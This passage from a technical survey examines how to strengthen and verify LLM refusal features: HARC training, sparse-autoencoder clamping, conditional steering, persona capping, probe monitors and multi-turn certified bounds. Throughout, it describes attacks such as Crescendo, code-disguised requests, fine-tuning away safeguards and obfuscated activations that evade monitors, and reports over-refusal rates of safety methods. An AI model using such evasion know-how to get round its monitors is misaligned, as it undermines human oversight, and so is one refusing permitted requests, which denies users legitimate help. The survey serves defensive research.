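Over-refusal also mostly fell, which is unusual for a safety method. On XSTest, the share of safe prompts refused fell from 10.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% for Qwen. On CoCoNot, another over-refusal test, Llama's rate rose slightly from 7.4% to 8.1%, while Qwen's fell from 9.4% to 4.2%. General ability scores barely changed. Ordinary refusal training on the same data gave Llama an attack score of 0.157 and made it refuse 23.9% of XSTest prompts. Circuit breakers came closer to the method's results on Llama, with an attack score of 0.120 and 11.3% of XSTest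 prompts refused, but they lowered Qwen's attack score much less, to 0.509.

The over-refusal result did not hold for larger models. On Llama-3.1-70B, HARC cut the attack score from 0.618 to 0.064, but refusals on CoCoNot rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. On Qwen2.5-72B, CoCoNot refusals rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

Training covers both the prompt and the answer because some attacks hide harm at the prompt, so only the answer can reveal it. The researchers' own comparison, which covers three of the four attacks and omits nested fiction, gives little support for using both. On Llama, the mean across the three attacks was 0.120 with the prompt losses alone, 0.113 with the answer losses alone, and 0.120 with both. On Qwen, the prompt losses alone did better than both together, at 0.147 against 0.173. The answer losses should have mattered most against the attack by a rewriting model, which had lowered the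 harm reading at the prompt, yet in both models the prompt losses alone reduced it further. Using both did give the lowest over-refusal, especially on Qwen.

Requests disguised as code improved least. Chua and colleagues say this is because activations that are nearly perpendicular to the two directions give the loss almost no gradient to work with. That doesn't follow from the formula. For a cosine reading $p$ and activation $h$, the gradient has length

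$$\|\nabla_h\, p\| = \frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2}}{\|h\|}$$

which is greatest when $p$ is zero. A likelier cause is the training data. The researchers checked that their harmful training prompts included none of the code-disguised test prompts, and the model may have seen few requests in that form. They suggest adding such attacks when computing the directions, which could help for either reason.

The researchers did not test adaptive attacks, so the results cover only attackers who know nothing about HARC. An attacker who can change the weights can undo HARC by training the model on a small number of harmful examples. After about 160, the Llama model behaved as it had before HARC. A model with ordinary refusal training lost its protection roughly as quickly, while circuit breakers lasted for about 400 examples. The researchers think HARC is easy to reverse because it changes only a few directions.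 This doesn't matter for a company that keeps its weights private, but it means HARC can't be relied on in an open model.

### Coupling or independence

Fail-closed alignment tries to make refusal mechanisms fail separately, whereas HARC trains the harm and refusal signals to rise together. If the coupling works as intended, either signal is enough for refusal, and an attacker has to suppress both. But an attack that lowers one signal may also lower the other. For two unit directions with cosine similarity $c$, moving an activation by $a$ against the first lowers the reading along the second by $ac$. At layer 27, before any training, $c$ for the two answer directions was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. In Qwen, an attack that lowered the refusal reading by 1 would therefore lower the harm reading by about 0.7 at the same token.

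After training, the two readings for harmful answers lay along a single diagonal in both models. Chua and colleagues present this as a success, and for ordinary harmful requests it is. But the same pattern would appear if the two signals had merged into one, in which case an attacker could suppress both at once.

Ablating the two directions separately and then together, as in any test for backups, would distinguish these cases. HARC's evaluation does not include this test, on which fail-closed alignment has its best results.

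A fair comparison would train the same base model with each method on the same prompts, tune both versions to the same over-refusal rate, and attack each with an adversary who knows its design. For HARC, the adversary would search for prompts that lower the harm and refusal readings at the same time. For the fail-closed model, the adversary would target all the known refusal directions. The comparison should also include Crescendo, a gradual attack, since neither team tested one.

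I would expect the answer to depend on how an attack works, but the experiment hasn't been run.

A developer could combine the two designs by training several refusal mechanisms and connecting each to the model's harm signal, though neither team tried this. Both designs may fail when the model doesn't detect harm, as with some requests disguised as code.

### Clamping a refusal latent

Developers can also strengthen refusal without changing the model's weights by steering it while it runs. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this early on with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on the model's sixth layer, had the model refuse one plainly harmful request, and found 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then raised each latent in turn on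 250 test prompts and chose the one that increased refusal most.

Their intervention, called clamping, fixes that latent at a constant value $c$ on every token. Since they also added back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, the effect on an activation $x$ is

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the latent's normal value and $d_i$ its direction. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering along one direction, with a larger push where the latent is less active.

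| | No steering | Safety system prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo attack success | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Grade-school maths accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

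The Crescendo figures are averages over five harmful goals, with about 100 conversations of up to ten turns for each goal. In one of the few direct tests of a strengthened refusal feature in adversarial conversations, clamping the feature at 12 cut the success rate by 23 points. A system prompt asking the model to be careful lowered it slightly more, with almost no loss of accuracy. But these figures are unstable. In another set of runs with what appears to be the same system prompt, Crescendo succeeded 71.2% of the time instead of 29.4%, a difference larger than the effect of the steering. O'Brien and colleagues see this discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to use a model as the judge.

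The loss of accuracy is easier to trust. The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-refusal didn't cause it. On multiple-choice questions, the model had become much more likely to choose C. Amplifying an unrelated latent for philosophy sometimes reduced accuracy even more, and led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss therefore seems to come from forcing a latent to a high value everywhere, rather than from anything specific to refusal.

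Smaller clamp values had much milder side effects. Clamping two refusal latents at 5 cut the success rate of gradient-optimised attack text from 53.8% to 8.0% without reducing maths accuracy. But the attackers had optimised that text against the unsteered model, so the result doesn't cover attackers who know about the clamp.

### Steering only some prompts

Most prompts are harmless, so an obvious way to reduce the damage is to steer only when something suggests harm. This is conditional steering. With $r$ for the refusal direction and $s(h)$ for a score such as the similarity between the activation $h$ and known harmful examples, the rule is

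$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda r & \text{if } s(h) > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

O'Brien and colleagues tried using a separate classifier to decide when to clamp. This raised refusal of harmful prompts by 27.6 points, less than the 37.7 from clamping all the time, because the classifier missed some of them. The classifier also adds a weakness, since an attack that causes it to miss a harmful prompt keeps the steering off.

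Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object that such rules depend on thresholds chosen by hand. They replace the threshold with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the push from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h, \qquad \Delta H_b = 0, \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R$$

The columns of $H_b$ and $H_m$ are activations from harmless and harmful prompts respectively, and every column of $R$ is the refusal direction $r$. Suppose harmless activations always lie along (1, 0) and a harmful one is (1, 2). A matrix that multiplies $r$ by half the second number gives the harmless activations no push and the harmful one a push of $r$. The method finds the null space of the harmless activations, the directions in which they have no component, and fits $\Delta$ within it.

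This protects harmless prompts only if they resemble the ones in $H_b$. A long, harmless conversation about an unusual subject may produce activations outside that set, and the matrix could then push the model towards refusing. $\Delta$ will also have little effect on a gradual attack whose activations look harmless, and such an attack would not trigger a gate either.

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested how selective these methods are on prompts close to a known failure. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or alarming words. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

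| Steering | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in general-knowledge accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Always on | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 |
| CAST, with a threshold | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 |
| AdaSteer, with variable strength | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 |

All three selective methods caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts than constant steering. But even with the best of them, Llama refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. CAST reduced the share of neighbours answered by 26 percentage points but hardly changed the general-knowledge score, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed this drop. AlphaSteer did better on Gemma-3-4B, which still answered 94.8% of harmless neighbours but refused only 65.8% of the harmful requests.

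CAST looked much weaker in HARC's evaluation, where it lowered the attack score on Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.430 to 0.355. The settings and the prompts both differed. PatchBench's harmful variants were paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which leave the harmful intent fairly visible. HARC's evaluation used attacks designed to hide that intent, and a gate that detects harm from activations would have more trouble with those. Canesse and colleagues tested single prompts, so their results don't show whether a gate would open at the right turn of a conversation.

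### Capping along the Assistant Axis

A developer could try to keep a model in the role that safety training gave it, instead of pushing it towards refusal. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that role in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in its normal manner and in 275 other roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a trickster. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for the role-played ones. A high reading on this axis means the model is behaving as it normally does.

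The researchers then tracked this reading through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The reading stayed in the normal range during help with coding and writing. It fell in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI, although the simulated user never attempted a jailbreak.

This drift looks gradual on average, but much of it depends on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues found that the text of a user's message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's reading, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reading had moved since the previous reply. Earlier turns still matter indirectly, because they shape what the user writes next. A single message can also bring the model back. In one conversation, Qwen took on the persona of a broker of illegal information and answered unethical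 questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its reading returned to normal, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

To test whether drift leads to harm, the researchers gave the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the first turn's reading and the rate of harmful answers had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading explains only 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. For instance, the demon role produced more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the Assistant. Readings near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

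Their intervention, activation capping, leaves the activation alone unless its reading falls too low. For an axis $v$ of length one and a limit $\tau$,

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

If the limit is 3 and the reading is 5, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the reading is 1, the minimum is −2, and subtracting −2 copies of $v$ raises the reading to 3. Despite its name, the cap therefore keeps the reading from falling below the limit. The researchers applied it at every token in eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama, all in the later half of each network. They set the limit near the average reading for normal Assistant answers, so the cap probably also slightly alters many ordinary replies.

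Capping cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the limit using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones. Before capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third still work with it.

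They also replayed several long conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind. The original Llama model endorsed the idea, but the capped model identified the messages as signs of serious distress. The replays kept the user's messages fixed, so they can't show what would happen if an attacker changed tactics in response to the new answers. Also, none of the three models was a frontier model or used written-out reasoning.

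Capping may do little against an attacker who doesn't try to move the model out of the Assistant role. Zhong and Li computed an Assistant Axis for their two smaller models and found that the compliant direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarities of 0.10 and 0.13), as was the refusal direction. Raising the reading along the axis would therefore hardly reduce compliance, and might increase it very slightly. A model can remain a polite and recognisable assistant while answering a request it should refuse, so a developer who caps its persona would still need a separate safeguard for refusal.

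## Why it is hard to show that a feature is invariant

Saying that a refusal feature holds up in adversarial conversations could mean that its reading stayed high in every conversation tested, that it also kept causing refusal, or that both would be true in any conversation an attacker might devise. Evidence for the first claim is only weak evidence for the third.

### Stable reading, stable effect and invariance

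Take a refusal feature with direction $\hat r$ and a conversation $c$ in which the model ought to refuse. The reading is $s(c) = \hat r^{\top}x(c)$, where $x(c)$ is the activation at a fixed layer and token. The effect is the amount of refusal that depends on the feature:

$$e(c) = P(\text{refuse} \mid c) - P(\text{refuse} \mid c,\ \text{feature ablated})$$

If the model has backups, the researcher should ablate the other known refusal features in both runs, since a backup could otherwise hide the effect.

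A feature has a stable reading if $s(c)$ stays above some level $\tau$ in every tested conversation. To show this, a researcher only has to replay conversations and record activations. The attention heads that Yin's team found active during successful attacks meet this standard, even though the model was complying.

A feature has a stable effect if $e(c)$ also stays above some level $\eta$. Testing this requires intervening at the turn in question. A result from the opening request can't replace one from the tenth turn, because Lampinen's team found that steering along a fixed direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

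Invariance extends both conditions to a whole class of conversations $C$:

$$\min_{c \in C} s(c) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{c \in C} e(c) \ge \eta$$

The minimum is taken over conversations that include those an adversary designs after studying the model, and no finite set of tests can compute it. A developer would need a proof, or an explanation of the model good enough to cover conversations nobody has tried. A determined search that finds no counterexamples is weaker evidence, but still useful. The developer also has to define $C$ precisely enough that someone could refute the claim, for example as "English conversations of up to ten turns with this version of the model" rather than "adversarial conversations", which is too vague to test.

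### What 200 trials without a failure show

Suppose a tester runs 200 conversations and the feature never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, so the result is compatible with one failure in every 67 conversations. Such a result can also easily happen by luck, because a feature that fails 0.5% of the time would pass all 200 trials in 37% of such tests.

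An attacker needs only one success. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The table shows how much testing it would take to rule out such an attacker. The last column uses the highest failure rate that the test does not rule out.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
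|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | Almost 100% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 4.9% |

Few experiments on refusal features approach even 3,000 conversations. Many also repeat attempts at a few goals, as Bullwinkel's team did with 20 attempts at each of ten goals. If every attempt at a given goal had the same outcome, those 200 trials would be only as informative as ten independent ones, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 1.5%. Real attempts fall somewhere between identical outcomes and full independence.

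A model's replies also vary between runs, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds on the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt. Its algorithm looks first at the continuations most likely to be harmful. This gives a useful lower bound even when harmful replies are extremely rare, but a lower bound can only show that a prompt is dangerous, not that it is safe.

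All these figures hold only for conversations drawn in the same way as the test conversations. *BEAVER* (2025) makes this condition explicit. It draws 300 independent prompts from a stated distribution of adversarial contexts about privacy, and concludes with 95% confidence that at least 42% of that distribution is risky for each of five models. A conclusion about a different distribution, such as gradual conversations about weapons, would require a new sample.

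### Attackers who choose their conversations

Invariance depends on the worst case in a class of conversations, but a random test estimates the average. If a feature fails on ten conversations in a class of 10,000, a random test of 200 would miss all ten about 82% of the time. The failure rate of 0.1% would fairly describe random use, but an adaptive attacker doesn't draw from the tester's distribution. An attacker who finds one of the ten can succeed every time.

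The attacker also learns from each refusal. If rewording a request as fiction gets a partial answer, the next attempt can build on that answer. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the success rate may climb as the attack continues. More trials from the original distribution wouldn't correct for this.

A probe's miss rate can depend heavily on who wrote the attacks. Kramár and colleagues built cyber-misuse probes for Gemini, and their preferred probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used a list of existing jailbreaks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a narrative, the same probe at the same threshold missed 42.5%. The researchers checked that the answers to the rewritten requests were still harmful.

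They call this second set adaptive red teaming, but each attack was a single rewrite. An earlier version, which gave the attacking model feedback over several rounds, had not worked significantly better. A more persistent attacker might do better still, and the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can optimise inputs to hide harm from activation monitors.

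### Features that pass by luck

When researchers use the same attacks to select and test a feature, it can look stable by chance alone. Suppose a researcher starts with the 33,000 or so latents in one layer of the autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B and keeps those that stay active under eight different attacks. If each latent had an even chance of staying active under each attack, about 130 would pass all eight by luck ($33{,}000/2^8$). Those latents would still fail on half of any new attacks, on average.

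The same bias appears in real experiments, even though real latents don't behave like coins. Kramár's team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and chose among them using separate validation data. The probe that did best on the final test often did much better than the one they had chosen. If they had chosen by test score, they would have reported a lower error rate without having a more reliable probe.

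Holding back whole families of attack gives a fairer estimate, but we can infer little from it about any other family, because directions from different attack frameworks overlap only partly. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2026 result that even leaving out one dataset at a time overstates how well probes generalise.

In their own experiments, all the activation monitors separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on held-out prompts like those in the training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. On reworded prompts, Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62, not far above guessing. Training it on 2,000 examples of each kind raised the figure only to 0.65, although a linear probe trained on the same data reached 0.81.

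Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. When Mishra's team tried it, the false alarms largely moved from one kind of harmless prompt to another. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag no more harmless prompts with alarming words than the model itself refused. The probe then flagged 59% of harmless prompts with jailbreak-style wording, while the models refused only 4% of them.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a related problem with pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. A probe can score the harmful request higher in every pair and still be hard to use, because the scores overlap across topics. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 6 and 4 in a pair about locks, and 9 and 7 in a pair about chemistry, a threshold of 5 flags the harmless chemistry request and a threshold of 8 misses the harmful request about locks.

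Other probes have done better. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained simple probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could seriously harm the user. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91 on real-world datasets unlike the training data. This is good evidence that a probe's reading can be stable under ordinary variation. But these probes detected a different property, and a high mean across datasets does not rule out inputs that an attacker could use to make them fail.

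### Other languages

An attacker can easily change the language of a conversation, so a class of conversations that leaves out most of the world's languages misses many easy variations. Xinpeng Wang and others reported in 2025 that a refusal direction computed in one language works in others if the model refuses reliably in the first. Only one language in their data, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, meaning that it has little digital text and few language tools.

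*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The experiment used Qwen2.5-14B and machine translations of standard harmful and harmless requests. Ivanova computed a refusal direction in each language, ablated it while the model processed harmful requests in all four languages, and measured how often the model complied.

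| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction transferred to every language, but ablating the Bashkir direction barely affected English refusals, and ablating the Tajik direction removed less than a third of them.

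The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik requests need care, because the model complied with most of those requests before any intervention. Ivanova therefore calculated how much of the remaining refusal each ablation removed:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of requests that the model answered. By this measure, the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik, and ablating the Bashkir direction made the model comply less often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably controls refusal in any language tested. That conclusion is too strong for the Tajik direction, since ablating it removed 63% of the remaining refusal in Belarusian.

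The poor transfer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has a separate refusal mechanism for each language. The model answers 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir, so its activations there may contain little refusal for a difference-in-means direction to capture. The layer could also be wrong. Ivanova took the English and Belarusian directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around 20 to 25. Translation errors may also have made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, especially in Bashkir, where Ivanova was least able to check them. All the results come from one model.

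A feature can transfer well to a new language in an ablation test and still give a defender weak protection there. Ablating the English refusal direction removed nearly all refusal in Bashkir and Tajik, but the model refused very little in those languages to begin with. Adding the direction, which is closer to what the proposal requires, cut compliance from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

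### Retrained models

A feature's direction can shift when developers update the model. If retraining turns the direction by an angle $\theta$, the old direction picks up only $\cos\theta$ of the signal. A turn of 60 degrees would reduce a reading of 5 to 2.5, and a monitor with a threshold of 3 would miss the feature even if the model still refused as before. The reading could also stay the same while later layers stopped using the feature.

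Such shifts occur during safety training, which is why HARC keeps recomputing its directions. Any finding that a reading or effect is stable therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, and a developer has to repeat the tests after an update.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes built for one target model and leaves open whether they would transfer to other deployed systems.

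### Features that linear tools miss

A refusal feature can be a nonlinear function of the activations instead of a direction. Suppose a model's activations on harmful requests are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those on harmless requests are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so difference-in-means gives a zero vector, and no straight line separates the groups. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every harmful request and −1 for every harmless one. A layer that can approximate this product could use it to trigger refusal.

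If a linear reading of a feature fades, the model may have lost the feature, or it may now represent it non-linearly. Coalson and Hong suggested that non-linear mechanisms might explain the refusals that survived ten ablations.

More flexible tools could look for such features, but they have their own problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then run the network on one input, replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds a variable with its value from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

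In a small network trained to compare two pairs of vectors, linear maps recovered the variables well in the early layers and much less well in the third. Non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in every layer, so the variables appeared to fade by the third layer only when measured with linear maps.

But on a task that involves working out which of two people receives an object, non-linear maps also matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, Sutter and colleagues proved that for any network and any algorithm, some map will align the two. One assumption is that no layer discards information about the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can use that information to carry out the algorithm even if the network doesn't.

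Linear tools may therefore miss a real refusal feature, while unrestricted maps may produce one that the model doesn't have. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, perhaps through extreme overfitting, not that it would work on new inputs. To check for this, a researcher can test the map on conversations that weren't used to fit it and apply the same procedure to a model with random weights. If that model also appears to have a "refusal feature", the result comes from the procedure rather than from anything the trained model learned.

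### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even without flexible maps, the evidence may fit more than one account of how a model refuses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

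They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that were consistent with the activations. They then started instead with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted, with 159 perfect matches in total.

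As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be smaller in language models. They argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should show why.

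Similarly, a refusal feature that has passed every test might respond to harm or to the way people usually phrase harmful requests. Both explanations predict the same readings on the tested conversations and the same result when a researcher ablates the feature. Their predictions differ for harmful requests in unusual wording, which are the kind an attacker would try.

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour well. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same system differently but predict the same experimental results, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. This reply works for a stable reading or a stable effect, since both concern conversations that someone has tested. Invariance also covers untested conversations, so if the competing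 explanations differ on those, the reply fails and the developer needs to know which explanation is right.

### Guarantees for small changes

Some guarantees do cover inputs that nobody has tested, provided that they differ only slightly from a known one. One method is voting. Suppose a system repeatedly shows a model ten randomly chosen words from a 100-word prompt and takes the majority decision. If an attacker replaces $r$ of the $N$ words and each vote uses $k$, the share of votes that see none of the replaced words is

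$$\binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With five words replaced, this share is 58%, so the attacker can change at most 42% of the votes. If 95% of the votes on the original prompt were for refusal, at least 53% still are, whatever the new words are. With ten words replaced, the share falls to 28%, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also requires a model that can recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words.

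*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem of this kind for single prompts. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes that attack text is fragile, so that changing at least $k$ of its characters leaves at most a small chance $\varepsilon$ that it still works. This is plausible for strings of near-random characters tuned by an automated search, but much less so for a persuasive message in ordinary English, which still works after a few typing errors.

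*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to conversations. It defines robustness over $k$ turns as the lowest probability that every turn stays safe, across all adversaries in a stated class. This is close to invariance because the adversary may adapt to the conversation so far, but it concerns the model's behaviour rather than a particular feature.

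The simplest bound multiplies the guarantees for each turn. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95 whatever the adversary does, ten turns are all safe with probability at least $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and twenty with probability at least $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Liu's team improve on this by grouping similar conversation states and separately bounding the risk within and between groups. They also estimate how often a conversation keeps most of its safety margin from one turn to the next, where the margin is its distance from the nearest unsafe state.

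| Llama 2 7B | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bound | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Improved bound | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Conversations that stayed safe under a Crescendo-style attack | 55% | 38% | 28% | 22% |

At 20 turns, the improved bound guarantees only a 2% chance that the conversation stays safe. GPT-4o had the highest bound of the six models, at 0.55 for five turns and 0.32 for ten. The formal guarantee also covers only adversaries who change each message by up to five characters. Crescendo writes entirely new messages, so the guarantee doesn't cover its results, even though they happened to stay above the bound.

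The method also relies on sampling. The theorem requires the worst case within each group of states, but Liu's team estimated its quantities from 100 samples per group. Even if none of 100 samples had failed, the 95% upper bound on failure would be about 3% per turn, and 20 turns at that rate would leave a 55% chance of staying safe. The groups came from 500 safe conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that these groups may not cover the states an attack can reach.

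### Proofs for small models

A proof could avoid sampling by working from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this with one-layer transformers with attention but no feed-forward blocks, trained to pick the largest number in a list. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a researcher writes a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the model. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with less computation, so the method also tests the explanation.

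In the 2024 experiments, each part of the explanation left a small error with no obvious structure. A worst-case proof has to cover the case where these errors all add up in the most damaging way. In larger models with many layers, the total could make the guarantee worthless.

Correct refusal is harder to define than the largest number in a list, and more computing power would not change that. A proof about the largest number can state exactly what the correct output is. A proof about refusal would need an equally exact definition of a harmful request, or would have to rely on a classifier's judgement, including its mistakes. These proofs also guarantee accuracy only over a stated distribution of inputs, so the guaranteed accuracy could be high even if the model failed on a conversation chosen by an attacker.

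### Raising the attacker's cost

A developer might argue that they don't need invariance, because a defence can be worthwhile if it makes attacks take many more attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Reducing the success rate from 0.5% to 0.005% raises this average from 200 attempts to 20,000, and lowers the chance of a success within 1,000 attempts from 99.3% to about 5%. The feature still fails on some conversations, but an attacker limited to 1,000 attempts will probably not find one.

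*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) treats risk as depending partly on how easily someone could find a harmful conversation, and estimates a conversation's complexity from its negative log probability under a language model. By this measure, a short, ordinary conversation that obtains a harmful answer indicates more risk than a long, improbable one. But the measure describes how likely the text is, and an automated attacker that searches well could reach an improbable conversation quickly.

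Measuring how much effort an attack takes is easier than showing that a feature is invariant. A developer can give skilled attackers a fixed budget, let them adapt, and record how many attempts they need. The result applies to those attackers and that budget, and better attack tools would reduce the number of attempts needed. The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit requests or close accounts, but someone with a copy of an open model can keep trying while paying only for computing time.

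The average number of attempts can also overstate the protection, because people can copy a successful conversation. If one person finds it after 20,000 attempts and posts it online, the next user may need only one.

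## Verifying several layers of safeguards together

A refusal feature doesn't have to withstand every attack if another safeguard catches the attacks that get past it. Companies that run large models therefore add safeguards around the model's own refusals. To find out how well these layers work overall, they have to test them together, because the error rates of single layers don't show how often two of them miss the same attack.

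### What each layer reads

| Layer | What it reads | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far, as the model processes it | At each reply |
| Activation monitor | The model's activations on the prompt and, in some systems, on the reply | While the model reads or writes |
| Input classifier | The user's text | Before the reply |
| Output classifier | The reply, alone or with the conversation before it | While the model writes |
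| Account-level review | Flags and logs from many conversations by one user | After several conversations |

These differences matter most in a gradual attack. An input classifier that reads only the newest message may detect only an ordinary question, and an output classifier that reads only the reply may lack the context that makes the reply harmful. The model and an activation monitor have access to the earlier turns, but either may fail to respond to them.

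Account-level review covers the longest period. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user and finally bans them. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities.

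Account-level review relies on flags from the other layers. It can do a lot against people who search for a jailbreak, since an attacker who fails fifty times before succeeding leaves plenty of flags to review. It can do little against someone who copies a working conversation from the internet if the other layers miss it, because that person may leave no flags at all.

### Deployed classifiers and probes

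*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier on prompts and another on replies as the model wrote them. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow or block. The system increased compute use by about 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier that reads each part of a reply together with the prompt. To save computing power, the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 first scores every exchange with a linear probe on the model's own activations, then escalates suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted sum of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's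 score (0.45).

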